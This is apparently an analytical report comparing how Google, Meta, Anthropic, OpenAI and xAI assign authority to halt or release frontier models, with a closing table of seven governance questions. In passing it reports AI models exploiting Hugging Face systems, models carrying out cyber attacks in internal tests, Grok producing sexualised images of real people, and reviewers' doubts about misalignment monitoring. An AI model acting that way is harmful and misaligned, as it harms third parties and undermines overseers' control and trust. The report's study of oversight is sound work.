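Public companies must report their finances in detail, but they do so by business segment, and neither Google DeepMind nor Meta Superintelligence Labs is a segment. Alphabet's segments are Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets. It reports shared AI research, including the cost of developing its general models, outside these segments under "Alphabet-level activities", which also include various corporate costs. These activities lost $16.8 billion in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. Outsiders can't tell how much of that was spent on Gemini, let alone on testing its safety.

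Meta attributed 82% of its 2025 costs to its apps and 18% to Reality Labs, which makes headsets and glasses. Those figures must include the AI lab's costs. Zuckerberg celebrated the lab's first model when Meta (2026) announced its first-quarter results, but the company gave no separate figures for the lab.

A larger company can leave more out of its disclosures, because companies only have to disclose what is material, which roughly means what a reasonable investor would consider important. If a lab abandoned a training run for safety reasons and lost $1 billion, the loss would be about 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue of $403 billion, and investors might never hear of it. The same loss would be 10% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, and would be hard to leave out. But a private developer doesn't have to file such reports at all, so outsiders may still learn more from a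 parent company's thin disclosures than they can about a private developer.

The filings also omit the people who run the labs. Meta's list of executive officers in April included its heads of finance, technology and product but not Alexandr Wang, although he sets the risk levels of its models. Alphabet's list of directors and executive officers didn't include Hassabis, who was then still running Google DeepMind. Companies publish pay details only for their top executive officers, so outsiders can't check whether a lab head's bonus depends on shipping a model on time.

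Kent Walker's global affairs department was due to take over Google's AI risk assessors in September. Walker received $29.1 million for 2025, nearly all of it in stock. Alphabet ties part of its executives' stock awards to how its shares perform against those of other large companies. Walker would therefore have a financial interest in the success of a launch that his staff might advise against.

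## The same questions put to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

Anthropic and OpenAI don't have a parent company with a search engine or a social network to run. If such a parent makes a control chain hard to trace, their chains should be easier to trace. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, allows a before-and-after comparison because it was independent until it became part of SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026.

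### Two executives at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Internal experts first assess the company's models and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues check for gaps and weak methods. The two executives then receive the report and the criticism, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow.

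The company answers the first two of the seven questions in its own text, which neither Google nor Meta does. The same two people have the authority to halt and to launch. The criticism also goes to the board with the report, so a reviewer's objection should be harder to lose than it was at Google before the launch of Bard.

The policy is less clear about individual launches. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a new model may well come out between reports. The scaling officer must approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but Anthropic doesn't define "relevant". If the new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis, but it doesn't specify who signs that analysis.

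Anthropic also has no published rule for a disagreement between the two executives. Suppose the scaling officer thinks a model's safeguards against biological misuse are too weak, and the chief executive thinks they are adequate. Read literally, the policy requires both to approve, so the model would be held back. But the scaling officer also decides how to interpret the policy and may report to the chief executive, so it is not known whose view would prevail.

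The policy doesn't name the scaling officer or say who appoints one. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, in October 2024. If he still holds it, both people who can refuse a release also have a large part in producing the models. Alexandr Wang has the same double role at Meta, though Anthropic requires two people to approve a release.

Anthropic does better than Meta on complaints. Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it to the scaling officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the scaling officer. If the complaint is about the scaling officer, staff must be able to take it to a board member.

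### What the board and the Trust can do

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, are above the executives. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company's original 2023 description, under which the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the Trust had become the majority.

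The Trust therefore helps decide who can dismiss the chief executive. No other body at the five companies combines that power with a ban on owning shares. However, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

The board and the Trust usually learn of decisions about particular models after they are made. The two executives approve a Risk Report and then "promptly share" it, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. In STPA's terms, the feedback is good but arrives after the control action. The directors could still use their general authority to order a reversal, and a closed model can be withdrawn, but undoing a decision is harder than withholding approval.

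The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves in one situation, when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger because other companies' models already pose it. An independent check on that argument makes sense, since any developer can use it to excuse almost anything.

But executives can approve a model alone if they conclude that its risk is low in absolute terms, whereas they need the board and the Trust to approve it if they conclude that the risk is high but competitors are no safer. An executive in a hurry has a reason to prefer the first conclusion. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the board and Trust's approval as necessary when a decision rests partly on marginal risk, but the July text requires it only when such analysis plays a "major role", and Anthropic doesn't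 state who decides what counts as major.

The Trust has some smaller powers that may matter more. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get the Trust's approval for the reviewers it chooses. The board must also consult the Trust before changing the policy.

### A power to stop without much of a duty

Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It rolled back that promise in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

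Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies only if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause.

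An outsider can tell who may stop a model at Anthropic, but those people must do so in only a few circumstances. If competitors are close behind, as they have been for most of the company's history, its rules allow the two executives to keep training even after a worrying test result.

### What Anthropic left out of its risk reports

Anthropic publishes a great deal about risk. Its August 2026 report ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company revealed in the report that its staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model, Model 2, which was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. It also raised its estimate of one category of risk from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyber attacks during internal tests. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on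 review before internal deployment.

METR's reviewers could compare this public version with the internal one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they believed its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

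Anthropic's executives base their decisions partly on monitoring. They had the withheld examples, so their picture may have been accurate, but a careful outsider who read all 186 pages would have been too confident.

METR's next publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), left out more. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That reason is believable, but it would also apply to nearly anything interesting about how AI is speeding up the company's research.

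A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic had judged that they had not, though with less confidence than before. The company makes such judgements itself, and they affect when outside review is compulsory. Unless the Trust requests a review, a heavily redacted report must be reviewed externally only once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

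Anthropic deserves some credit. It had the right to veto the October review and did not change the review's conclusions. For the November work, it agreed that METR could disclose whether redactions affected the findings. Readers at least know that evidence is missing. But METR's access came from an agreement with Anthropic, and being a standalone developer did not lead Anthropic to show the public what it showed METR.

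### Who advises and who decides at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* clearly separates advising from deciding. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most capable models, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. An appendix defines "leadership" as the chief executive or someone he designates, and allows the board to reverse a decision.

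The advisory group is therefore a source of feedback, however expert its members are. A spokesperson quoted in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* identified Sandhini Agarwal as its chair in 2025 and said its leadership rotates every year. Her term should have ended by late 2026, and it is not publicly clear who chairs the group now.

OpenAI (2025) told governments that its Safety and Security Committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved." When OpenAI restructured its business that October, Delaware's attorney general recorded a stronger power. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. No committee of Alphabet's or Meta's board has a comparable published power.

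Both statements are about releases, and neither gives the committee a specific power to halt training or internal use, although the board could presumably halt either. Nobody has reported the committee delaying a release against the chief executive's wishes, so outsiders can't tell how well the power works in practice. OpenAI's board had more formal than effective power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

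OpenAI's newest governance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, adds little. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to meet its obligations in California and the European Union. It makes two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for managing risk, and refers readers to the older framework for details of deployment decisions. A model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the document does not specify who approves it.

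The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Two months before the reported disbanding, the company had listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its new framework. If the advisory group lost the staff who prepared its evidence, it would keep its formal position in the chain, but its advice would be less useful.

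### The pause of August 2026

OpenAI has stopped part of a frontier model's training for safety reasons and said so. None of the other four companies is publicly known to have done the same.

The first stop came after OpenAI models exploited systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

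The second concerned Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber attacks. At that level a model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

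OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company described the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

This is better evidence than a late product because OpenAI stated its reason, described what had stopped, and said it would need more evidence that its safeguards worked and its models were aligned before starting again. The pause also delayed research and required monitoring that took up roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. According to a White House official quoted by Axios, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra's release.

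Both announcements use "we" throughout, so readers can't tell who ordered the pause. Altman could have ordered it on the advisory group's recommendation, or the head of research could have ordered it alone and told everyone else later. The board's committee may have insisted on the pause or only been notified of it. OpenAI used its power to stop, but without the named individual and independent observer that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for.

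OpenAI was more specific about lower levels of the company. If its monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams don't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity". On-call staff can therefore act without first consulting the chief executive. But "expected" is weaker than "required", and OpenAI doesn't explain who may overrule the teams or restart the run.

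The pause was also temporary. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the company planned to make the model available soon, with its most advanced cyber capabilities restricted to a group of testers at first. By October, OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

### xAI before and after SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and an early filing in Nevada listed him as its only director. The company began as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024. In March 2025 it merged with X, Musk's social network. xAI was therefore already part of a group with another large business for its last ten months of independence, which makes that period an imperfect baseline for this comparison.

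SpaceX announced that it had acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk ran both companies. News reports at the time said xAI shareholders would receive 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, valuing SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

#### Risk owners and the safety framework

Before the deal, xAI's main safety document was a risk management framework from August 2025. It provided for "risk owners", staff who would each be responsible for a danger such as cyber attacks or loss of control. It didn't name them or make clear whether they could refuse a release or only advise on it.

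The framework did set a numerical limit for release. A model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This limit is easy to check, but it is generous, and somebody still has to refuse the launch if a model exceeds it. The company's record on disclosure was also poor. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one the following month.

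CNN reported in January 2026, weeks before the deal, that Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok. At the time, the chatbot was producing sexualised images of real people at users' request. The report suggests that Musk held the effective power, but it is weaker evidence than a document stating who approves a model.

After the acquisition, outsiders still don't know who the risk owners are or what they can refuse. California's law required the company to publish a safety framework before and after the deal, regardless of who owned the company.

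#### What the securities filings added

Outsiders learned most about the board. As a private company, xAI had no duty to describe its directors publicly. SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, and a company that does so must disclose its directors, executive officers, largest shareholders and main risks. The filings showed that Musk had a large majority of the votes. Unlike Alphabet and Meta, SpaceX also reported AI as a separate business segment, so investors could see its revenue and losses.

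Joining a parent company, SpaceX, made xAI's finances and the top of the chain easier to see because securities law required disclosure. xAI would have had to make similar disclosures if it had gone public by itself, and the acquisition might have revealed nothing more if SpaceX had stayed private.

The filings help much less with model launches. An investor can learn how much SpaceX spends on AI, but it is still about as hard as before to find out who reads a new model's test results or whether anyone besides Musk could hold back its release.

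We can't conclude much more from the comparison, because the same man controlled the lab before and after it formally changed owners. When Google bought DeepMind, the founders gained a boss who could overrule them, so that purchase is a better test of how a new owner affects a lab's authority.

### Five companies, seven questions

Each grade below applies to the answer beside it, not to the whole chain. Where two people or bodies share a power, the cell gives the better-established answer.

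| Question | Google | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who may stop development? | Inferred: Kavukcuoglu or Pichai | Inferred: chief AI officer or Zuckerberg | Documented: chief executive and scaling officer | Inferred: chief executive | Inferred: Musk |
| 2. Who may refuse a release? | Inferred: Launch Review forum | Documented: chief AI officer | Documented: chief executive and scaling officer | Documented: chief executive, or the board's safety committee | Inferred: Musk |
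| 3. Who appoints and can remove that person? | Unknown: the forum's members are not public | Inferred: Zuckerberg | Documented: the board, for the chief executive | Documented: the board, for the chief executive | Documented: Musk, through his votes |
| 4. Does that person also answer for shipping? | Unknown | Reported: yes | Inferred: yes | Inferred: yes, for the chief executive | Inferred: yes |
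| 5. Who settles a disagreement? | Inferred: Pichai | Inferred: chief AI officer, then Zuckerberg | Unknown | Documented: chief executive, whom the board can reverse | Inferred: Musk |
| 6. What reaches the board? | Unknown: AI risks "as needed" | Unknown: no stated duty to pass on test results | Documented: Risk Reports with internal feedback | Documented: oversight of major releases | Unknown |
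| 7. What must the company publish? | Documented: legal minimum | Documented: legal minimum, plus its own promised reports | Documented: legal minimum, plus Risk Reports | Documented: legal minimum | Documented: legal minimum |

Anthropic and OpenAI each have five documented answers, Meta and SpaceX each have two, and Google has one. Five companies are too few for these totals to show whether a parent company hides the chain, even though the pattern seems to support that idea strongly. The rows also have different explanations.

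The case that ownership matters is strongest for question 6. Anthropic's directors have one main business to oversee, so a report on the risks of its models naturally goes to all of them. Alphabet's directors also have to follow advertising, cloud computing and antitrust suits, which leaves them less time for a model's test results. Alphabet could still send its risk committee the same kind of report, but it has more reasons not to than a company that does little except build models.

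OpenAI complicates this because it also has a parent. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, and the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. California and Delaware could bargain over OpenAI's restructuring because it had started as a charity. They secured 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the agreements. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. OpenAI's documented answers are therefore due in large part to law and to a parent with no other products to sell. Whether a lab has a parent may matter less than what other business the parent has.

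The law almost completely explains the answers to question 7. California's SB 53 sets much the same minimum for all five companies, and none of them has to publish who approved a model or who objected. The companies that go further do so under their own policies, which they can change.

Company policy also explains why Google and Meta differ on question 2. Both labs are inside advertising companies with powerful founders, but Meta gives the job title of the person who approves a launch, while Google refers to a "governance function". Google named three councils in early 2025 and removed them later that year without any change of owner, and it could restore them at any time.

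The same goes for promises to stop. Google removed its wording about a hold on development in September 2025, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in February 2026, and Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" in April 2026. Google and Meta have embedded labs and Anthropic is a standalone developer, so competition is a likelier cause than ownership. Anthropic cited competition as its reason. New laws that can turn a published promise into a liability may also have contributed.

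The developers' ages explain little of the difference between them, since DeepMind is the oldest of the five and xAI the youngest, and both have few documented answers. But Anthropic, founded in 2021, had the advantage of designing its Trust before it had much revenue to protect, whereas DeepMind's founders sought independence from a company that already owned them.

At Meta and SpaceX, having a controlling founder seems to matter more than the lab's position within the company. Outsiders can infer who would win an argument at either company because the chief executive also controls the votes that elect the board. At SpaceX, the answer is clear only because so little can stop Musk. Questions 3 and 5 are harder to answer for Anthropic, where two executives, a board and a Trust share power and nobody has published what happens when the two executives disagree.
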